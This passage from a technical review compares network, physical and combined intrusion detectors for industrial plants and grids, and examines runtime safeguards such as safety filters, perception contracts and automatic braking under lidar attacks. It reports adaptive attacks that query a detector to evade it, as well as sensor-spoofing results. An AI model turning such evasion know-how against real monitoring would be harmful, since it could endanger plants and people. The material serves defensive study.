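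The closest test of detectors running side by side is *IPAL* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2022), which applied two network methods and three process methods to the water-distribution recordings. The network methods, which analyzed message timing and order, detected all but one of the denial-of-service attacks. Two of the process methods detected several pump breakdowns and other physical attacks, while the third detected none of these. Both groups detected some man-in-the-middle attacks, with the network methods usually detecting them earlier, but the scans went almost undetected.

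These results show that the two kinds of detector complement each other, but not that merging their data would help further, because Wolsing and colleagues did not score a combined detector. They also excluded from the comparison continuous false alerts from two of the network models, which they traced to gaps in the training data and a missing safety margin. They consider these faults easy to fix, but the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms would remain.

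### Paired recordings from a power grid

Hoque and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on a public dataset that pairs network traffic with electrical measurements. They divided the data into half-second windows, each with 22 physical and 12 network features. The windows covered normal operation and five kinds of attack: a backdoor, password guessing, false data, ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a computer. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the class of each window.

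| Test | Physical data | Network data | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled: windows assigned to training or testing at random | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Blocked: neighbouring windows kept together | Not tested | Not tested | 0.93 |
| Rolling: training on earlier data and testing on the next block, eight times | Not tested | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Final hold-out: training on the first 75% of each class and testing on the rest | Not tested | Not tested | 0.80 |

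The scores are macro-F1. Only the first row compares the three kinds of data, and it uses the least realistic test. Shuffling often puts a window in the test set and its near-identical neighbour in the training set. Blocking removes most of this leakage and lowers the combined detector's score by 0.03. The larger drops in the later tests come from drift, meaning that conditions change during the recording. Scores in the eight rolling tests ranged from 0.77 to 0.97.

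Under shuffling, the combined detector scored 0.11 higher than the network detector. If the network detector's score had fallen as much as the combined detector's in the rolling tests, that lead would have stayed the same. If it had stayed at 0.85, the lead would have shrunk to 0.03, and the combined detector would have scored lower than the network detector on the final hold-out. Hoque and colleagues also tested four other types of model on the combined data. Across all five types, scores were 0.05 to 0.12 lower in the rolling tests than under shuffling, so the choice of test changed the score by up to about as much as the choice of data did.

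The dataset's creators recorded each class in a separate session, which causes another problem that none of the tests removes. If the network happened to carry more background traffic during the ransomware recording, a classifier could identify the ransomware by the volume of traffic, without learning anything about ransomware. Later windows from that session would contain the same clue, so testing on later data would not expose the mistake. The random forest relied most on the number of packets and their total length, which could easily reflect the session instead of the attack. Hoque and colleagues accept this and treat the scores as an upper limit.

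The dataset is also small, with 1,529 windows totalling less than 13 minutes, and attacks make up 77 per cent of the windows. The combined detector found every false-data window in one shuffled test, but the false data were conspicuous, raising the variation in the measured current to about 11 standard deviations above normal. The injections in the simulated 14-bus grid described earlier were stealthy, and there the combined detector found no kind of attack that the separate detectors had missed.

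### Attacks on the combined detector

Hoque and colleagues then tried to fool the detector trained on the paired data by changing each feature by at most a tenth of its standard deviation.

| Attack on the features | Macro-F1, original detector | Macro-F1 after training on such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | – |
| Random search, physical features | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Attack designed on a substitute model, physical features | 0.80 | 0.90 |
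| Adaptive attack, physical features | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive attack, physical and network features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

An adaptive attacker repeatedly queries the detector and adjusts the changes based on its outputs. The researchers produced the fall to 0.34 by editing the detector's inputs directly. A real attacker would have to send packets or alter measurements, and one extra packet changes the packet count, the total length and several other features together. Altered electrical measurements must also agree with one another to avoid detection by the residual test. The experiment ignored these restrictions, so Hoque and colleagues present the scores as bounds on the damage within that budget, not as the results of attacks that anyone could carry out on a grid.

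The figures can support either side of the dispute. Because the detector read more data, the attacker had more features to manipulate. But an attacker who could change only the physical features left the detector's score at 0.67, and needed access to the network features as well to do more damage. The paper includes no test of the same attacks on single-layer detectors, so its results cannot show whether combining the data made the detector easier or harder to fool.

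Physically feasible attacks reduced a trained detector's recall to 26 per cent on the simulated grid, so physical restrictions alone do not protect such a detector. That detector used only measurements, and no comparable test exists for the one that combines data from several layers.

### Quality of the field's tests

Three of the historical results, from *CyPhERS*, the 2022 assessment by Müller and colleagues, and the side-by-side comparison in *IPAL*, use the same water-distribution recordings. These last about two and a half hours in total, and because the results share them, they are not independent confirmations.

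The labels in these recordings also contain errors. While developing CyPhERS, Müller and colleagues found attacks labelled with the wrong start or end time, at least one attack attributed to the wrong device, and anomalies with no label. They judged a meaningful numerical evaluation impractical and reported only qualitative results. The 2022 assessment had already calculated its F1 scores from the same dataset, so a correct alarm on an unlabelled anomaly would have counted as a false alarm. Nobody has established whether the errors favoured the network detectors or the combined ones.

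Weak comparisons are common in the wider field. Wolsing and colleagues surveyed 53 industrial detection systems and found that researchers usually designed each one for a particular industry and communication protocol. The researchers seldom compared systems or checked claims that a system would work elsewhere. In the 2022 assessment, Müller and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of detectors that used both network and physical data. Some of those studies had no network-only comparison, and others used parts of the same attack in both training and testing. Three studies of robotic vehicles found a benefit from adding physical data, but did not test whether the detectors could tell attacks from physical faults.

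*IPAL* shows how much a detector's results can depend on the recording. A detector based on average message timing caught 98 per cent of the altered packets in one man-in-the-middle recording, with no false alarms and without examining the values inside the messages. It caught none in more advanced attacks on a power grid. A detector based on message order missed every packet of the man-in-the-middle attack but caught 95 per cent of the packets in the grid attacks. If a study had used only one of these detectors to represent "network data", the choice could have determined whether adding physical data appeared useful.

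This evidence is enough to show that a network detector is not sufficient by itself, but it supports merging the data much more weakly. A convincing test would compare a combined detector with two separate ones at the same total false-alarm rate, keep whole attacks out of the training data, and record both normal operation and several kinds of attack in each session. None of the experiments above did all three.

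### False alarms, timing and new routes for attack

The simplest ensemble raises an alarm whenever any of its detectors does. If five detectors each flag 2 per cent of normal cases, and their errors are independent, the ensemble flags

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent.

If two detectors must agree before raising an alarm, they produce fewer false alarms but miss attacks that leave evidence in only one layer. They can instead split a fixed allowance of false alarms, as in the tank example, but each then needs a stricter threshold.

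The problem remains when data are combined early. The best combined classifier in the 2022 assessment wrongly flagged 86 of 1,546 normal seconds, or about 200 seconds in every hour. The researchers reduced the errors by reporting the most common of the last six verdicts, which raised macro-F1 from 0.88 to 0.91 on part of the test data. But the classifier then took three seconds to detect denial-of-service and man-in-the-middle attacks, which it had previously caught at once. That delay hardly matters for a tank that takes 15 minutes to overflow, but in three seconds a car at 40 mph would travel about 54 metres, twice its stopping distance in the braking example.

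Protection against manipulation can also cause false alarms. Hoque and colleagues tested a defence that adds random noise to the features and takes a majority vote. It kept macro-F1 at 0.80 under the adaptive attack on physical features, compared with 0.67 without the defence, but it flagged 9.1 per cent of normal windows. At two windows a second, it would raise about 650 false alarms an hour.

Combining layers also requires matching data that arrive at very different rates, which can discard evidence of an attack. The water-distribution network produced an average of 2,633 records a second, and the physical sensors produced one. Berge and Li averaged the network data over each second and removed the internet addresses. An engineer's workstation may contact hundreds of devices in a second, and an average would hide a single malicious address among them. The 2022 assessment avoided this problem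 by recording whether any packet in each second had an unusual value.

Combining layers is harder when data from one of them are missing. Hoque and colleagues kept only the windows that contained both network and physical data, and Sahu and colleagues removed records with no physical traffic. This is convenient in an experiment, but a detector that discarded incomplete data in a plant would examine nothing while an attacker blocked one of the streams. It would also ignore the early part of many attacks, because, as Sahu and colleagues note, an intruder may explore a network for months before anything physical changes. An ensemble handles missing data better because its network detector can raise an alarm without physical data.

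The detector also depends on accurate timestamps. An attacker who shifted one layer's clock, as in the attacks on lidar timing, could make the detector compare a command with the physical response to a different command. The equipment that collects the data can also give attackers another route. Someone who takes over a server with two-way connections to both the control network and the office network may be able to cross between them, which the plant's zones were supposed to prevent. One-way links reduce this risk but require more equipment.

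Hoque and colleagues suggest checking physical data only when the network detector is uncertain, which would use less physical data than checking every window. On the recorded grid traffic described earlier, the network detector missed most attacks that manipulated values, but its confidence was below 70 per cent in 91 to 96 per cent of the missed windows. The researchers could not test the physical check on this traffic because the dataset contains no physical measurements. Their approach would also miss any attack that the network detector confidently classified as normal.

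### No learning component in the control loop

The main experiments that evaluated a combined detector or compared detectors across layers used five datasets: the simulated grid from 2021, the simulated 14-bus grid of Hoque and colleagues, the water-distribution recordings, the water-treatment recordings and the paired grid recordings. None of these systems has a learning component in its control loop, and the only trained models in the experiments are the detectors. The water plants use programmable controllers that follow written instructions, and the grids use conventional monitoring and control.

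The results from the water-distribution plant are limited evidence about AI-enabled systems. The plant repeats a fixed cycle of filling and emptying its tanks, and its devices exchange messages in regular patterns, so departures from normal are fairly easy to recognise. Müller and colleagues warn in the 2022 assessment that weather and customer behaviour already make power systems more variable. A driverless car's decisions vary with every street, so a detector would have to learn a much wider range of normal combinations of network traffic, commands and movement. More variation in normal behaviour generally means more false alarms or lower recall.

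The detector may also need different data. The driving model that Cercola and colleagues studied recognised an obstacle and still planned to drive into it. There was no intruder on the network and the car moved as commanded, so a detector that combined network traffic with wheel speeds would have found nothing unusual. It would have needed to compare the recognised obstacle with the planned trajectory, both of which are inside the learning components. Aion compares camera and lidar data in this way. For systems controlled by learning components, the claim that a combined detector finds more attacks than separate detectors is still a prediction.

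## Whether a final safeguard stops what detection misses

A final safeguard only has to recognise a command that is about to cause harm, while a detector has to recognise the attack itself. If the safeguard does this reliably, it should work equally well whether the command came from a forged message, a poisoned model or a design error, and defenders could leave much of the attack chain unanalysed. Whether it is reliable depends mostly on where it gets its information.

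### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, which divides control among three parts. A primary controller, which may be a pilot or a trained model that nobody can fully verify, operates the machine. A monitor checks the machine's state and the primary controller's commands, and a simple backup controller takes over if those commands would lead to danger.

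The F-16's system did not have to identify the cause of the dive, and it would have pulled up in the same way if a faulty autopilot or a forged command had caused the same dive. Engineers can also verify the monitor and the backup without analysing the primary controller. If that controller is a trained model, the work does not grow with the model's size, and engineers do not have to repeat it after retraining. By contrast, analysts have to rerun an attack graph after each configuration change.

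The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It has not hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. For a car at speed v, with a stationary obstacle at distance d and maximum braking b, the state is safe only if

d ≥ v² / (2b).

### Braking on a wrong distance

A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can slow by 5 metres a second every second needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If there is no reaction delay, a safeguard that brakes fully when an obstacle is 40 metres away stops the car just in time, whatever the driving software has commanded.

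Now suppose that the safeguard uses a distance that is 10 metres too long. It brakes when the reported distance is 40 metres and the true distance is 30. The speed at impact is

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 metres a second.

The safeguard worked as designed, but the car still hit the obstacle at half its initial speed. A car that starts braking e metres too late hits the obstacle at √(2 × b × e), where b is its braking deceleration, whatever its initial speed, as long as e is less than the stopping distance. Even a 1-metre error gives an impact at 3.2 metres a second.

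If the safeguard has an independent distance sensor that reads correctly, and it acts on the shorter of the two distances, it brakes at a true 40 metres and prevents the collision, however the dangerous command arose. The safeguard can still fail if the attack or fault passes through something it also uses, such as the lidar, which is the common-cause failure discussed earlier. An attacker may also target the safeguard directly.

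Acting on the shorter distance lets an attacker stop the car by making either sensor report an obstacle that is too close.

### Safety filters and control barrier functions

Switching to full braking at the last moment is harsh. If the monitor returns control as soon as the state is safe again, the machine may also switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. A safety filter intervenes more gradually. At each step, it leaves the desired command unchanged if it satisfies a safety condition, and otherwise replaces it with the closest command that does.

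The condition often comes from a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the machine has some safety margin and zero at the edge of the safe region. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, give the version for a controller that works in steps:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, the machine may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin in one step. It can approach the edge ever more slowly but can't cross it.

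When time is continuous, the condition becomes that h may not fall faster than γ × h. For the car, a suitable function is h = d − v² / (2b), the distance left over after a full stop. If a is the car's acceleration, working out how fast h changes gives the limit

a ≤ b × (γh / v − 1).

With γ at 1 per second and the car at 20 metres a second, the filter enforces these limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | What the filter permits |
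|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | Holding speed, but not accelerating |
| 50 m | 10 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

The simple switch would have done nothing until the car was 40 metres from the obstacle. However, both designs fail if the measured distance is 10 metres too long. The filter then keeps its calculated margin above zero but still lets the car reach the obstacle at up to 10 metres a second.

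Engineers disagree about which design is better. Hobbs and colleagues associate chattering with switching and present filters of this kind as the smoother alternative, though one that needs more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes chattering to barrier-function filters and describes switching as better suited to machines with little computing power and tight deadlines.

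Filters can considerably improve the behaviour of a learning component. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put one on a robot arm whose trained model turns images and instructions into movements. On a benchmark of cluttered scenes, the collision avoidance rate rose from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent without any retraining, and the arm also completed more tasks. These tests did not include an attacker. The filter derives its barrier function from perception data, so an attacker who hid an obstacle from the sensors could also remove it from the filter's calculation.

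The mathematical guarantee also assumes that a safe command always exists. For the car it does, because full braking keeps h from falling. A robot with many joints, working among people and furniture, may get into a position where every available movement breaks at least one condition. *Physical AI* lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrections the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation finds no answer. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that each of seven filter designs could let a humanoid robot collide with its surroundings, even without false sensor data or compromised software, because the right settings depend on the task and the environment.

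### Automatic braking with false lidar objects

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (December 2025), Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested how a car's final safeguard responds when it receives the same false object list as the rest of the system. They simulated two rule-based controllers. Automatic emergency braking acted when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and adaptive cruise control kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. They altered the detector's output to reproduce errors that earlier attacks had caused, such as missing cars, false obstacles and wrong distances, instead of attacking a lidar themselves.

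They report no collisions in 720 undisturbed runs across six driving situations. They then added the errors and later tested three changes to the controllers.

| Error in the object list | Original controllers | With a change to the controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead missing for more than 0.4 seconds, on a highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs | Collision in 9.4%, with cautious slowing when detections become unstable |
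| False obstacle, on a highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs | 63.7% less false emergency braking when an obstacle must appear in three consecutive frames |
| Detections that come and go | Braking oscillated in 52.4% of runs | Oscillation eliminated in 78.5% of affected runs, with a limit on how quickly braking can change |
| Distance 20% too long, on a highway | Braking 0.5 seconds late on average | Not reported separately |

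Cars missing from the list caused the collisions. When a car reappeared, emergency braking treated it as new and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds. False obstacles caused no collisions directly, but the needless braking left following traffic less room to stop. Nearly three quarters of the false obstacles that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a simple persistence rule removed many of the false stops.

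With all three changes active, collisions fell by 68.9 per cent across all situations. When the car ahead disappeared from the object list, nearly one highway run in ten still ended in a collision, because no rule applied to the list can restore a car that has been missing from it for long enough. The cautious slowing also made journeys 6.8 per cent longer. A persistence rule also delays braking. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, and the car in the braking example travels 4 metres in that time. If a real obstacle first appears when the car has just enough room to stop, the delay means the car hits it at about 6.3 metres a second.

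These percentages come from one simulator, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. Emergency braking activated in 6.1 per cent of the undisturbed runs, yet the lowest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds, above the 1.2-second trigger. The controllers may have underestimated the time to collision, or one of the figures may be wrong. The overall pattern is easier to trust than the exact rates. A safeguard that reads only the planner's object list can smooth out brief errors but has no other data to correct long ones.

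### Perception contracts

Independent sensors are one remedy. Another is to give the controller an honest account of how wrong its information may be. A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the machine, the range of outputs that the perception software may produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, require two things of it:

- **Conformance.** The software's actual output always falls within the range.
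- **Correctness.** The controller keeps the machine safe whichever output in the range it receives.

Suppose a contract allows the reported distance to be up to 10 metres too long or too short. To satisfy correctness, the car in the braking example must brake fully once the reported distance is 50 metres, because the true distance may be 40. The car is then safe with the false reading that caused the earlier collision, but it stops up to 20 metres short of the obstacle when the reported distance is too short.

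Engineers can test the perception software for conformance and analyse the controller for correctness, so two teams can work separately as long as they agree on the range. A contract is then a local check whose limit comes from cross-layer analysis. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) used contracts to establish when an aircraft can land by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The method also identified conditions that might break the guarantee, such as a low sun.

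Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse while the car is driving. Their method works out which true states could have produced the camera software's report, then steers and brakes for the riskiest one. A network trained on about 5,000 examples from simulated drives in 20 kinds of weather estimates this set of states. They tested the method on adaptive cruise control with lane keeping in 54 scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real perception software it was safe only in the nine with clear skies. In the other 45, it left its lane or hit the car in front.

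The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. Journeys took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception, so the method did not achieve safety by driving very slowly. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to broken conformance, meaning the true state lay outside the estimated set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The controller also seems to have mattered, since nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering method and another method had none.

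Rain and fog caused all of these errors. An attacker would look for an error larger than any in the training data, which the guarantee does not cover. Experts also have to specify in advance which conditions affect perception, and they are unlikely to list a sticker or a false echo alongside weather conditions.

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a safety filter designed to withstand deliberate interference. The filter assumes that an attacker can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, and uses the perception network's weights to calculate every state estimate that such changes could produce. It then overrides the controller whenever a command would be unsafe for any state in that range. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second, an attack on the camera images steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on the runway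 with it. The calculation took about a third of the time available at each step. However, the images were only 8 by 16 pixels, and the precomputation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine's state. The safety guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker changes the pixels by more than the assumed limit.

Tan and colleagues instead assume that the attacker controls a limited number of sensors and can make them report anything. Their filter leaves out each possible combination of suspect readings in turn, finds the states that fit the rest, and picks a command that is safe for all of those states. They tested it on a drone that had to stay inside a square. With an ordinary safety filter, falsifying one of two position readings pushed the drone over the boundary in two of four simulated attacks and in three of four on real hardware. With the new filter, the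 drone returned to the square and stayed there. However, the second position reading in the hardware tests was a copy of the first. Two real sensors would have different errors, so the filter would need a wider margin.

In the five-layer scheme, one of the three methods defends against ordinary errors caused by bad weather, another against a bounded change to an image, and the third against a single compromised sensor. An attacker who falsifies both sensors or repaints the scene violates the assumptions of all three.

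### Safety responses that expose the plant

In the cases so far, the safeguard's action ended the danger. In a plant, it often starts a procedure in which staff investigate the alarm, connect diagnostic equipment and restart machinery while the attacker may still be on the network. Podder and colleagues argue that attack models wrongly end at these responses, although a response can let the attacker reach a computer that was unreachable before.

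Their Safety Graph joins an attack graph to two tools from safety engineering. A fault tree shows how small faults combine into large ones. An event tree lists the steps that follow a fault, in order, with a yes or no for whether the operator carries out each one. As in the attack graph described earlier, a step adds some facts to the current state s and removes others, but a safety step has two possible effects:

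s′ = (s \ removed if done) ∪ added if done, when the operator carries out the step;

s′ = (s \ removed if skipped) ∪ added if skipped, when the operator does not.

All three parts use the same list of facts, so a fact that a safety step adds can be the precondition of an attack.

The test case was a simulated chemical plant with a faulty pressure sensor. When the model contained only attacks and faults, the search found a path to a fall in reactor pressure but none to a rupture. In the third of the six steps prescribed for the sensor fault, staff inspect the controller's program from an engineering workstation that is normally off the network. Connecting the workstation was considered harmless in the procedure, but it allowed an attacker who was already inside the network to reach the workstation and corrupt the controller's pressure settings. The search then found a path to a reactor rupture.

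Podder and colleagues also varied which of the six steps the operator carried out. Skipping the inspection closed the path, but this is a poor remedy because the inspection is meant to find a corrupted controller. Isolating the workstation during the diagnosis closed the same path without removing the inspection. The search slows as paths get longer, and the number of rounds of attack, fault and response affected search time most.

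The case supports cross-layer analysis, since a safety team would have approved the procedure and a network team would not have had the workstation on its map. But the people involved were following a written procedure, and this was not a case of an automatic safeguard letting the attacker in by blocking a command. The modelled path also included a failure of the plant's technical protection before the reactor ruptured. A mechanical relief valve, which no software setting can change, would probably have stopped the sequence at that point. The case therefore also supports having a safeguard that shares nothing with the controller.

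### False stops and machines that cannot stop

Operators may switch off a safeguard that intervenes too often. The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they settled on a limit of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. An alert pilot would have acted by then, and so does not regard a later intervention as a nuisance.

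The acceptable balance differs between machines. Lift doors can reopen needlessly many times a day, because passengers lose only a few seconds and can take the stairs. But a false emergency stop by a car on a highway is itself a hazard. If the car runs ten tests a second, limiting false stops to one in 1,000 hours allows at most one false detection in 36 million tests. If errors were independent, requiring three consecutive detections would raise the allowed rate to about one in 330. However, perception errors cluster, and in the simulated lidar attacks the three-frame rule removed less than two thirds of the false stops. An attacker who wants to halt traffic can keep a false obstacle in view for as long as the rule requires.

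The backup also needs somewhere safe to take the machine. A car or a hovering drone can usually stop, and Tan and colleagues' drone holds its position when its filter finds no safe command. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its designers may have it circle clear of terrain and other traffic, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids its neighbours. Like the balancing humanoid mentioned earlier, both need a controller that keeps working after the intervention. That controller needs a position estimate, and if the estimate is false, a circling aircraft may hit a hillside.

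For the same reason, the F-16's system does not intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it intervened with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It is also inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and at very low speeds. Each exclusion prevents a dangerous intervention but leaves the pilot as the remaining safeguard. An aircraft without a pilot would need a second backup that does not rely on the failed unit.
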